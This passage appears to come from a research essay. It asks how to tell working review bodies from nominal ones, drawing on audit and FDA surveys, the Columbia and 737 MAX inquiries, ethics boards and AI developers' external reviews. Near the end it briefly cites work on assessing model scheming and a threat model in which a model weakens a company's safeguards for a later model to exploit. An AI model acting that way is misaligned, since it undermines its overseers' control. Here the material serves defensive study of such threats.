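The auditors surveyed worked about 65 hours a week on average in their last busy season, with peaks of about 80. More than half thought that audit quality starts to fall when auditors work more than 60 hours a week, while 29 percent thought that hours made no difference. On average, then, they were working past the point at which many of them expected quality to fall. Persellin and colleagues argue that auditors who know this and carry on either don't care about quality, which the other answers contradict,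 or are under too much pressure to do the job they would like to do.

The survey also asked for examples of workload raising or lowering quality. Of the 299 respondents who were still auditors, 167 gave at least one example, and 86 percent of those, or just under half of all the current auditors, described only harm. Among pressures inside the firm, respondents most often mentioned deadlines and staff shortages. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison also found, in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, that senior auditors faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and that most of them found it more stressful. Junior staff experienced the two about equally.

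Persellin and colleagues cite work by Agoglia and others in which overloaded auditors still tended to choose a more thorough form of review when the risk of a misstatement was high. If safety reviewers do the same, they may keep reviewing dangerous cases carefully by neglecting routine ones, provided they can tell them apart.

Some evidence links complaints about workload to the quality of the work. Temple University's *Do highly satisfied employees produce better audits?* (2021) reports that Jagan Krishnan and Joshua Khavis compared auditors' views of their employers with the quality of the audits. Job satisfaction had no association with quality, but firms that scored better on work-life balance produced better audits. Khavis explains in Manne (2021) that high workloads can impair auditors' judgement and lead to compromised procedures. The association doesn't prove that long hours caused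 the poor audits, but it suggests that a company wanting early warning of bad reviews should ask its reviewers about their hours rather than their morale.

### Review boards for algorithms

The interviews closest to the subject of AI review bodies are in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). Between July and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, out of 35 they had contacted. Eight had a board at their organisation that reviewed algorithms: four in health care, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. The interviews ended before OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group, and they are better evidence about hospitals and banks than about frontier developers.

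Five of the eight boards could refuse a project, and all five were in health care or finance. The technology company's board reviewed documentation as part of the release process but had no power to decide. Of the five boards that could refuse, one required a unanimous vote and another left the decision to its co-chairs. This difference would matter when time is short, because one unconvinced member can hold up a unanimous vote but can't stop two co-chairs from deciding.

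Review times varied widely. At one financial company, low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, reviewing a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. These times include waiting, but the week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks still looks short beside the longer reviews.

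Nearly all interviewees struggled to say what success would mean for a board. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, one looked for an absence of overdue findings, and one took a lack of public failures as a good sign. None of these measures would reveal a hurried review. The number of approvals goes up when reviewers read less, and a lack of public failures may only mean that they haven't happened yet. Two interviewees wanted to count the mistakes that a review caught. That is a better measure, but a rushed board can still catch enough easy mistakes to look effective.

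Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its AI, but they base this on the impressions of people who could not say how they would measure effectiveness. Their interview script included questions about what had worked well and what hadn't, but none about whether running out of time had ever led a board to approve something, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Seven interviewees did say that people saw governance as losing money by slowing development, and three said that fast deployment ranked above ethics. One described responsible-AI staff as among the first to be fired, because they have nothing to show for the problems they prevent.

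The ethics staff in the 2023 study by Ali and colleagues had to bargain with product teams for time and were in a weaker position than a board that can refuse approval. Reviewers in the staff's position may never record a refusal, because nobody has formally asked for their approval.

In July 2026, Axios reported more recent complaints about short testing periods, but these came through a journalist rather than a survey.

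### Non-response and the question of harm

To show how much non-response could distort the FDA figures, the table gives the lowest and highest share of all 846 eligible staff who could have given each answer. The lowest assumes that none of the staff who didn't reply would have given that answer, and the highest assumes that all of them would have. Both assume that all 401 respondents answered every question.

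| Answer | Share of respondents | If no non-respondent agreed | If every non-respondent agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months is too short for a priority drug | 58% | 27% | 80% |
| Ten months is too short for a standard drug | 25% | 12% | 64% |
| Felt pressure to approve despite reservations | 18% | 9% | 61% |
| Little or no room for differing opinions | 21% | 10% | 63% |

Neither extreme is realistic, but the lower one gives a minimum. Even if nobody who skipped the survey had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations, about one reviewer in eleven had. Those who didn't respond may also have had worse experiences than those who did. The inspector general acknowledged that some staff might not have responded because they doubted that the survey was really anonymous. Because it was anonymous, nobody could check how the two groups differed.

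Former auditors were less satisfied with the profession than current ones, but the two groups gave similar answers about workload and quality. This suggests that resentment wasn't driving the answers, since former auditors should then have given more negative ones.

People's interests can also bias their answers in either direction. Staff who say they need more time may get more colleagues, and the FDA was about to receive higher fees that it expected to pay for nearly 300 new employees. Someone who admits to inventing an inquiry gains nothing and could lose their career. Admissions of shortcuts are therefore more credible than complaints about deadlines, and people probably take more shortcuts than they admit.

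The surveys provide the least evidence about harm. The inspector general had no evidence of a danger to public health, but had not looked for any. By the drug centre's own count, 2.5 percent of new drugs submitted in the ten years before the deadlines were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 2.8 percent of those submitted in the ten years after. The later drugs had been on sale for less time, however, so more of their problems may still have been undiscovered. Reviewers can't fill this gap from memory, because even if they remember skipping a check, they can't report faults that nobody found.

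A better study would ask reviewers to note, as they close each file, what they had no time to check, and would then follow what happened to each product. None of these surveys did that. An AI company could easily start such a record, but it would struggle to keep the answers anonymous. The FDA's drug centre had more than 800 eligible staff, but in a safety team of ten, a manager could probably guess who wrote what.

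## Inquiries into review bodies that failed in other industries

Surveys depend on what reviewers are willing to admit, but official investigators can read reviewers' emails, listen to recordings of their meetings and question their managers, so they can often establish what a review body knew and when. Investigators have done this after a space shuttle was lost and after two airliners crashed, and have also examined the boards that protect people in medical experiments, and in each case the reviewers still had their role on paper.

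### The damage to Columbia

In January 2003 the American space agency, NASA, launched the shuttle Columbia on a 16-day mission. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing. During the return to Earth on 1 February, superheated air entered the hole. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats NASA's organisation as just as important a cause as the foam.

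NASA staff saw the impact on film the day after launch, and a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team began to estimate the damage. They used a mathematical tool called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. Crater predicted that the foam might have gone through the heat protection. The engineers discounted this result because they knew the tool usually overestimated damage, but they agreed that they needed pictures of the wing.

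The Defense Department could have taken such pictures, and staff made three separate requests for them. One manager had already phoned the department when the chair of the Mission Management Team, which supervised the flight, had the request stopped. Managers spent more effort finding out who was asking and whether the pictures were a "mandatory requirement" than considering what the pictures might reveal. They also expected the engineers to prove that the foam had made the shuttle unsafe, which was very hard to do without the pictures. The mission would continue by default until somebody proved it.

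The engineers also had too little time with the decision-makers. NASA's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days. Staff shortened the engineers' briefing to fit the schedule for a lower-level meeting, where it still took 40 minutes, and the Mission Management Team then spent three minutes on it.

The damage estimate was due on 24 January, the ninth day of the flight. NASA later studied whether the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued Columbia's crew, and the investigators concluded that a rescue was conceivable if managers had known of catastrophic damage before the seventh day. Even a correct estimate on 24 January would have come too late for that plan. Nobody had worked out when NASA would need the estimate, because managers had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem.

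People at the meetings also felt unable to object. Engineers told investigators that they might have been ridiculed for raising contrary views about safety. Members of the Mission Management Team felt pressure to stay quiet on matters outside their speciality and to be brief on those within it. Safety staff attended the meetings but were largely silent. The chair herself doubted NASA's justification for flying after an earlier foam strike, and called it "lousy" in an email.

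More time by itself would probably not have saved Columbia, because another week with the Crater model could easily have produced the same reassuring estimate. Pictures might not have helped either. NASA's rescue study assumed that they would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to go outside to inspect the wing. But by asking for pictures, managers would at least have treated the damage as an open question. Losing the freedom to pursue that question therefore did the most harm, because it also kept the engineers from getting the information they needed.

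Time pressure did affect NASA's managers. They were anxious to launch a section of the International Space Station on schedule, and while Columbia was still in orbit they began to examine how the foam strike might change later launch dates.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The safety staff's silence had a long history. The shuttle programme bought safety services from offices at NASA's centres, so it paid for the people who were supposed to check it. One official held four roles across the programme, a centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch. Safety staff could rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue in a meeting where, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it, "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". Aghion and Tirole described this loss of real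 authority in theory.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked NASA for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office at headquarters but left its funding dependent on other programmes. Congress's auditors found in 1990 that this arrangement was not independent, though it may have appeared adequate, and another team made a similar criticism in 1999. NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent during the 1990s, according to the aviation journalist Warwick.

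The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be the only body allowed to waive a technical standard, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. They also recommended requiring pictures of every shuttle in orbit. Engineers would then get this information without having to argue for it. Neither measure would guarantee reviewers a minimum amount of time.

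Organisations with independent technical authorities had good records. The US Navy had operated nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, independently verifies Air Force launches. Those launches had a 2.9 percent failure rate, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on each one, so the whole difference can't be attributed to verification.

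NASA set up the technical authority under its chief engineer, and later spread the role among its engineering, safety and medical staff. The arrangement was tested publicly in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended delaying a launch of the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned another area of foam on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. The two officials stated their dissent but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July.

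That was a great improvement on 2003, since the new arrangement gave reviewers much more freedom to disagree, their objections reached the person who decided, and the officials could explain them in public. However, the administrator who overruled them was also responsible for the schedule, so the final decision was still exposed to the pressure to fly.

### The advisory panel that resigned

NASA also had outside advisers. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. It could study NASA's operations and publish its views but couldn't stop a launch.

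The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's record before the loss of Columbia was mixed. In 1996 it concluded that NASA's transfer of shuttle work to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks, a judgement that looked too generous three years later, after several close calls. But it was right about some matters that NASA neglected. In a report it finished before the accident, the panel repeated its call for a way for crews to escape from a damaged shuttle, and noted that the programme had not committed to one (House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Needs to Heed ASAP's Call for a Shuttle Crew Escape System* (2003)).

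All nine members of NASA's safety panel and two consultants resigned in September 2003, after the accident investigators and Congress had criticised the panel's lack of influence, FlightGlobal reported. The chair wrote that their departure would leave NASA and Congress free to reshape the panel. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reports that some of those who resigned were frustrated because NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough.

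Two weeks later a dozen former members, including three of those who had just resigned, issued a harsher statement claiming that NASA had never received enough money to fly the shuttle at minimal risk, and that it had dismissed or forced out panel members who argued with it about safety (*Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003)). The former members had an interest in blaming NASA, because investigators had just criticised their panel. If they were right, though, NASA could make the panel more agreeable without changing its charter, and people who read the panel's reports would see only that its members were less worried than before.

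The resignations led NASA to review the panel's charter, and the panel continued with new members. But the resignations came nearly eight months after the accident, too late to influence the decisions that had led to it.

### Boeing's delegated reviewers

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, to delegate certification work to employees of the companies it regulates. At Boeing, these employees check designs and test results for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. Nearly all manufacturers use this arrangement, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. It makes sense because a company's engineers know a new aircraft better than a government inspector can.

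NASA's safety staff knew less than the people running the programme they checked. Boeing's delegated reviewers could know as much as anyone, so the danger was that they would not feel free to use or share what they knew.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inside the company knew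 about the test result, but Boeing did not give it to the FAA.

The FAA would have had good reason to question the assumption if it had learned of the 10-second response. More time to review the file would not have helped inspectors who did not know about the test. Boeing had also played down the fact that MCAS was a new function, because calling it new could have led to closer scrutiny and more pilot training.

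The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when certification of the 737 MAX was under way. Of the delegated employees who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence, more than two years before the second crash, that a substantial minority of its reviewers might not report pressure, though the survey didn't show how often pressure had changed a decision.

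Schedule pressure added to the problem. Boeing was competing with Airbus, and managers on the 737 MAX programme had a countdown clock in a meeting room. Some of the committee's evidence of schedule pressure concerns production staff rather than the delegated reviewers.

FAA staff did not reliably correct for this. According to the committee, FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. It called the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient" (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and politicians investigating a disaster have reasons to prefer a damning conclusion. But the central findings are much harder to dismiss as partisan because they come from Boeing's internal documents.

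Congress let the FAA keep delegating reviews to manufacturers but tried to protect the reviewers. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people a company selects as reviewers and forbids the company from interfering with them. It also created an expert panel to examine how manufacturers manage these reviewers.

The panel's report on Boeing, published in February 2024, found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture. The reviewers are Boeing employees who hold legally protected authority from the regulator. Boeing had changed their reporting lines, which reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

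### Ethics boards with too many studies

Medical research has a longer history of committee review. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most experiments on people before they start and review them at least once a year after that. The board can refuse a study or demand changes. In the 1990s, most boards belonged to hospitals and universities, and their members were largely volunteers.

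*Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, warned that boards reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Investigators visited boards at six academic health centres, attended meetings and gathered data from about 75 boards. At the six centres, new studies had increased by an average of 42 percent in five years. Staffing and budgets had stayed the same at many boards.

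The most recent meetings at these centres typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda included 18 new studies, 43 amendments to approved ones, 21 reports of harm to participants and 9 reviews under a faster procedure. Members would have had about eight minutes for each new study if they had discussed nothing else, or less than two minutes per item if they had divided the time equally among all 91.

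Boards did more work than their meeting time suggests, because they often asked one or two members to read a study beforehand and summarise it for the rest. This used volunteers' time efficiently, but on some boards there was little or no discussion unless an assigned reader raised a concern, which left only one or two voters with an informed opinion. Annual checks suffered most. The investigators watched one board approve several, with some amendments, in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. One member said he skimmed the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked nothing if none had.

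Boards were also short of information. They received boxes of harm reports with too little context to interpret them, and the FDA typically didn't tell them about warning letters it had sent to researchers. Research sponsors could take a study to another board without disclosing that the first had already reviewed it. Independent boards, which sponsors pay directly, often finished an initial review in little more than a week, while the university boards rarely finished one within a month. A board could therefore lose business by asking more questions than its competitors.

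The HHS Office of Inspector General did not claim that participants were suffering widespread harm, and its investigators had not audited individual decisions. Two professional associations considered some of the report's wording alarmist. A companion report found that staffing was a difficulty as well as workload, because boards with few studies had seen no significant increase in work but many had less than one full-time employee to run them. The 1998 findings are strong evidence that working conditions were strained, though only weak evidence of how many approvals were wrong.

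The investigators recommended adequate resources, more outside members, training, and a requirement that sponsors disclose earlier reviews. They also wanted regular evaluations of the boards' performance, because boards mostly judged themselves by the absence of complaints. CancerNetwork reported that few of the reforms were in place nearly two years later.

### One fictitious study and three boards

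In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested some boards. Congress wanted to know whether boards were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers chose them for speed and price (BioWorld). *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the study to three independent boards, which responded very differently.

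| Board | Questions or checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for minor edits. Did not check a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device | "Probably very safe"; approved unanimously |
| 2 | Asked for the results of animal tests that the study mentioned | An employee called it "junk"; rejected |
| 3 | Asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions | A member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board"; rejected unanimously |

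The investigation provides unusually good evidence about review quality because the investigators knew the right answer and three boards judged the same proposal. One board approved it, although it had the authority to refuse and could have caught the false claim by searching a public database. The other two boards asked for documents that did not exist, and the investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to answer.

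Coast IRB, the company that ran the first board, replied that the study had looked low-risk and that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials (BioWorld). Most review systems do assume applicants are honest, but the other boards noticed the device's risk from the study itself. The FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules and had failed to do the robust review that approval requires, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

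Three boards are too few to estimate how common such approvals were. Even if the investigators had chosen the boards at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent, but they chose ones with light paperwork. They also didn't vary how much time the boards had, so nobody can say whether Coast was hurried, careless or short of expertise.

The test does show how a sponsor can get around careful boards by applying to others. If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study and the sponsor needs only one approval, trying three boards in turn gives it about a 70 percent chance of getting one.

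Kutz's team also set up a fake review board, with invented officials and a mailbox instead of an office. The board advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The team had no medical expertise, but it could legally have approved the site for this privately funded trial. The health department had also registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Department officials admitted that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

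In January 2023, 25 years after the inspector general's warning, the Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies inspected relatively few ethics boards each year and had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect participants effectively. Its recommendations included bringing experts together to examine possible measures.

### Axon's ethics board

In 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lost its say over a particular decision. Axon had appointed the board's outside experts to advise it on the ethics of its technology. The board had no veto, but when it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras in 2019, Axon agreed not to do so at that time. No official inquiry examined the 2022 events, so this account depends on public statements by the company and by the board members who left.

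In spring 2022 the board considered a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against the trial and began preparing a public report. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also discussed what controls a trial would need.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted a public debate about ways to stop mass shootings, and the shooting made the matter seem urgent. The plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and the board had little notice and no chance to review it properly. Members said they had pleaded with the company to hold back.

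The members had lost time and information, but they were still free to speak. They objected publicly, and nine decided to resign. Axon announced on 5 June that it was pausing the project, and the nine published their resignation statement the next day. Smith mentioned the departures in his statement announcing the pause, so he already knew about them.

The resignations probably had some effect. The 8-to-4 vote had not stopped Axon from announcing a larger version of the project, but the company paused it within days of the public dispute. Other people were criticising the plan at the time, though, so Axon might have paused it anyway. The members' public objections may also have mattered more than their leaving.

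If the resignations did contribute, the board still had influence even after the company had bypassed it. Its members had outside jobs and reputations, so they could leave without much personal risk, and by leaving they showed customers and the public that they objected, which they could not have done through a confidential vote. Boeing's delegated reviewers would have risked their livelihoods by doing the same. A company that expects its advisers to resign publicly also has a reason to listen to them beforehand.

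However, advisers who resign give up a lot to influence one decision. The nine lost their access to Axon's future plans, and the company later created a new advisory group. Axon could also still resume the project it had paused. Resignation works best as a threat that advisers rarely have to carry out, and NASA's panel resigned too late to use it that way.

### What inquiries leave out

Governments rarely investigate reviews that went well, so the record can make almost any feature of a failed organisation look like a cause. Suppose investigators study ten disasters and find that reviewers were hurried before nine of them. This would be strong evidence against haste if reviewers were hurried on only one in ten successful projects, but no evidence if they were hurried on nine in ten. Inquiry reports usually don't include the rate for successful projects.

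Columbia was lost on the shuttle programme's 113th flight, and Challenger was the only earlier shuttle lost. Many of the other missions had similar schedule pressure and safety offices that lacked independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, when engineers found faulty wiring or cracked parts that could obviously lead to disaster. Managers failed to show the same caution about foam, partly because it had come off many times without destroying a shuttle, and each safe return made the next strike seem less alarming.

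Safe shuttle returns don't prove that the earlier reviews were good. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA may have been lucky about where it hit. Inquiries miss the flights that returned safely, and anyone who judged the reviews by counting accidents would wrongly treat the decisions behind these flights as sound.

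Hindsight is another difficulty, because once investigators know that foam destroyed Columbia's wing, the engineers' requests for pictures stand out from the hundreds of other concerns in a mission's files. The investigators tried to correct for this by reconstructing how each foam strike had looked at the time, but they could not do the same for all the warnings that turned out to be harmless.

The 1998 study of ethics boards, the test with a fictitious device and the 2024 panel on Boeing are less exposed to this bias because none was meant to explain a particular accident. But they provide less evidence about harm. The inspector general saw hurried meetings without knowing which approvals were wrong, and the fictitious device never reached a patient.

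Accident records usually omit cases like the 2006 launch of Discovery. Two senior officials advised against flying, but NASA's administrator overruled them, and the crew returned safely. No accident board therefore had to determine whether his judgement was sound or the crew was lucky. If foam had destroyed the shuttle, investigators would probably have treated his decision as another example of NASA ignoring its engineers.

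## How to tell a working review body from a nominal one

Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to grade a review body by its results. No one could tell from Discovery's safe return, for example, whether NASA's administrator had judged the risk well. It is more practical to check the conditions a review body's members work in, and then to test whether they catch faults.

### Nine conditions an outsider can check

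The review period should start only when the file is complete, so that days spent waiting for transcripts don't count towards the reviewers' time. Bowman's student groups gained almost nothing from plain fact sheets unless they also had time to use them. An outsider can check how long reviewers had with the complete file by comparing the date the last document arrived with the date the reviewers answered. A developer can start the period early by calling a file complete and then adding to it, so the reviewers should decide when it is complete.

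A long review period achieves little without enough staff. If the ethics boards that federal investigators visited in the 1990s had divided their meeting time equally, they would have had less than two minutes for each item. Reviewer-hours per file are a better measure of staffing than committee size, because some members may never open the file.

A project should wait until its reviewers have finished. Patent examiners, who grant by default, granted more patents when a promotion cut the time they had for each application. But a rule that projects must wait can become meaningless if executives respond to a backlog by accepting weaker evidence.

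Reviewers need the right to obtain documents and to talk privately with any employee. Boeing's regulator, for example, never received the simulator result that would have given it reason to question the 737 MAX's software. A company can appear open by handing over more files than anyone could read, or by offering interviews with a few staff it has chosen. A log of reviewers' requests and the company's refusals would reveal the restricted interviews, but not the excess of files.

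Reviewers should also choose their own questions. OpenAI's terms kept the Hugging Face investigators from examining whether its planned fixes were adequate. Apollo Research gives a technical reason for a wide scope, arguing that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming and that assessors should look at earlier versions, the reward signals used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. A company can appear to let reviewers choose their questions while withholding the material they need to answer them.

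The review body's files should record dissent, and the company should protect the dissenters. The inspector general found one documented disagreement in the files of 15 new drugs, although 18 percent of the FDA reviewers who answered his survey had at some time felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. Unanimous minutes are therefore weak evidence that members agreed. Written judgements from each member before the meeting are better evidence, provided that members don't expect to suffer for them. But a company can also fake dissent by assigning someone to play the critic.

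The people who run a project shouldn't be able to remove its reviewers. In Boeing's internal survey, 29 percent of the delegated employees who replied worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a partial remedy common in finance. A team independent of senior management checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. It could also receive concerns from whistleblowers, though Schuett warns that senior managers can still capture it. Senior managers can also decline to renew a critic's one-year term, which few outsiders would notice.

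Reviewers should be able to publish their findings, and the company shouldn't be able to change them because they are unfavourable. In May 2026, METR could say publicly that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a company can also weaken a report by redacting details. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid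 Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Readers can trust a redacted report more if its reviewers saw the full version and are allowed to comment on the redactions. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a review of a later report, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

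Finally, the review should change some decisions. METR (2026) may show a review having some effect. METR reviewed the version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report dated 11 February 2026, then received another dated 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. If METR's comments prompted the revision, the review improved the document, which is not the same as changing a decision about the model. Companies can fake this condition too, by having reviewers "require" something the developer already meant to do.

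### Which conditions are necessary

A review body needs information, enough working hours to use it, and freedom to ask the questions the decision depends on. If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia had a week, but without pictures of the wing, another week probably wouldn't have helped. Someone who can stop the project also has to hear the body's findings and be willing to act on them.

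A default that projects wait for review, secure membership, recorded dissent and the right to publish help protect a review body if the company's leaders stop wanting hard questions. Reviewers could do good work without these protections while leaders still want such questions. The right to publish is close to necessary for outside evaluators, who usually can't stop a project.

The protections can partly replace one another. A committee that can delay a project can use that power to bargain for more complete information. Axon's advisers had no veto, but they had outside jobs and could resign publicly. It would therefore be a mistake to score a body by how many of the nine conditions it meets, especially since a committee that meets eight but has no access to the test results is still nominal.

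Headcounts, minutes and completion dates are the easiest signs to fake, because the company records them itself. An unfavourable report that the reviewers published under their own name is much harder to fake.

### A record without refusals

Refusals seem to offer a simpler test, since a body that never says no looks like a rubber stamp. Suppose that 10 percent of proposals are seriously flawed. A working body catches 80 percent of the flawed ones, a nominal body catches 5 percent, and neither refuses a sound proposal. The working body then refuses 8 percent of all proposals and the nominal body 0.5 percent. The chance of 20 approvals in a row is

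working body: 0.92^20 ≈ 0.19

nominal body: 0.995^20 ≈ 0.90

An observer who started with even odds should now put the chance that the body is nominal at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.19), or about 83 percent.

This assumes that developers send the same mix of proposals to both bodies. In practice, a team that expects a working body to catch a flaw has reason to fix it first or drop the project. The table keeps the share of flawed proposals at 10 percent for the nominal body, which deters nobody, and lowers it for the working body.

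| Flawed share of proposals under the working body | Chance of 20 approvals from the working body | Chance that a body with 20 approvals is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.72 | 56% |
| 1% | 0.85 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 0.92 | 49% |

When review strongly deters flawed proposals, an observer can learn almost nothing from an unbroken record of approvals. If fewer than about one proposal in 160 is flawed, the record is very slight evidence that the body works. A longer record doesn't help much. If 2 percent are flawed, another 20 approvals raise the chance that the body is nominal only from 56 to 61 percent, and an AI company with a handful of major releases a year would need several years to reach that many.

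An actual refusal is more informative. In the original example, the working body has an 81 percent chance of refusing at least one of 20 proposals, compared with about 10 percent for the nominal body. But a company that knows outsiders are counting refusals can submit a project it has already decided to drop. Outsiders also need to know who refused. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't said whether any review body changed the outcome.

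### Planted faults, second reviews and logs

Approval records are ambiguous because nobody knows how many of the proposals were flawed. A tester can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults. Suppose the tester hides one in each of five files. With the same detection rates as before, the working body has a 94 percent chance of finding at least three, while the nominal body has about a 0.1 percent chance. Five planted faults therefore distinguish the two far better than 20 approvals do. Deterrence doesn't affect the result, because the tester chose how many files to put faults in. Congressional investigators used this approach when they sent a fictitious device to three ethics boards.

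At an AI company, the planted fault could be a summary that contradicts the transcripts, or a claim that a team ran a test it never ran. The tester could use the file of a retired model, so that nothing is released if the body approves it by mistake. The launch team can't run the exercise, but an internal audit team like the one Schuett describes could. Planted faults cover only the kinds of fault the tester thought of, so a body could catch every planted fault and still miss a danger nobody has imagined.

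A company can estimate how many faults its hurried reviewers miss by giving some of their files to another team with more time. Suppose the hurried reviewers find 12 faults in a system. The slower team, which hasn't seen their list, finds 15, including 9 of the same faults. The hurried reviewers therefore found 60 percent of the slower team's faults. If they also found 60 percent of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two teams found 18 between them, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations.

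*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the closest example from AI, a review done part-time over three months. The reviewers recommend making an independent list of the ways a system could cause harm, then comparing it with the developer's. Their own list included a model that weakens a company's safeguards, leaving a gap for a later model to exploit. They also found that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without scheming. But nobody outside DeepMind knows what its internal reviewers had found, so the exercise can't measure how much a faster review missed.

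The easiest of these checks is to keep a log of the conditions reviewers impose. Before the review, the developer files its plan, including the tests and safeguards it already intends to use. The log then records each change the reviewers required and whether the developer made it. Without the earlier plan, nobody can tell whether a change came from the reviewers or was something the developer already intended to do.

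Someone also has to check that conditions are met after approval, which is difficult for models that only employees use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oversight board and a separate team for internal use, which would enforce company policy through technical monitoring and human review. Records from this monitoring would show whether a condition had any effect.

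### Published standards and laws

The most detailed voluntary standard is AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026). Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to have as much access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the board. Companies could redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' information, and only within a time limit. The signatories also want several evaluation organisations at each company, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

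These terms cover most of the nine conditions, but they don't set a minimum time for a review or give reviewers the power to make a project wait. The letter also isn't binding. It refers to a more formal set of terms, the AEF-1 standard, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Some signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better access, though many others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, don't work for evaluators.

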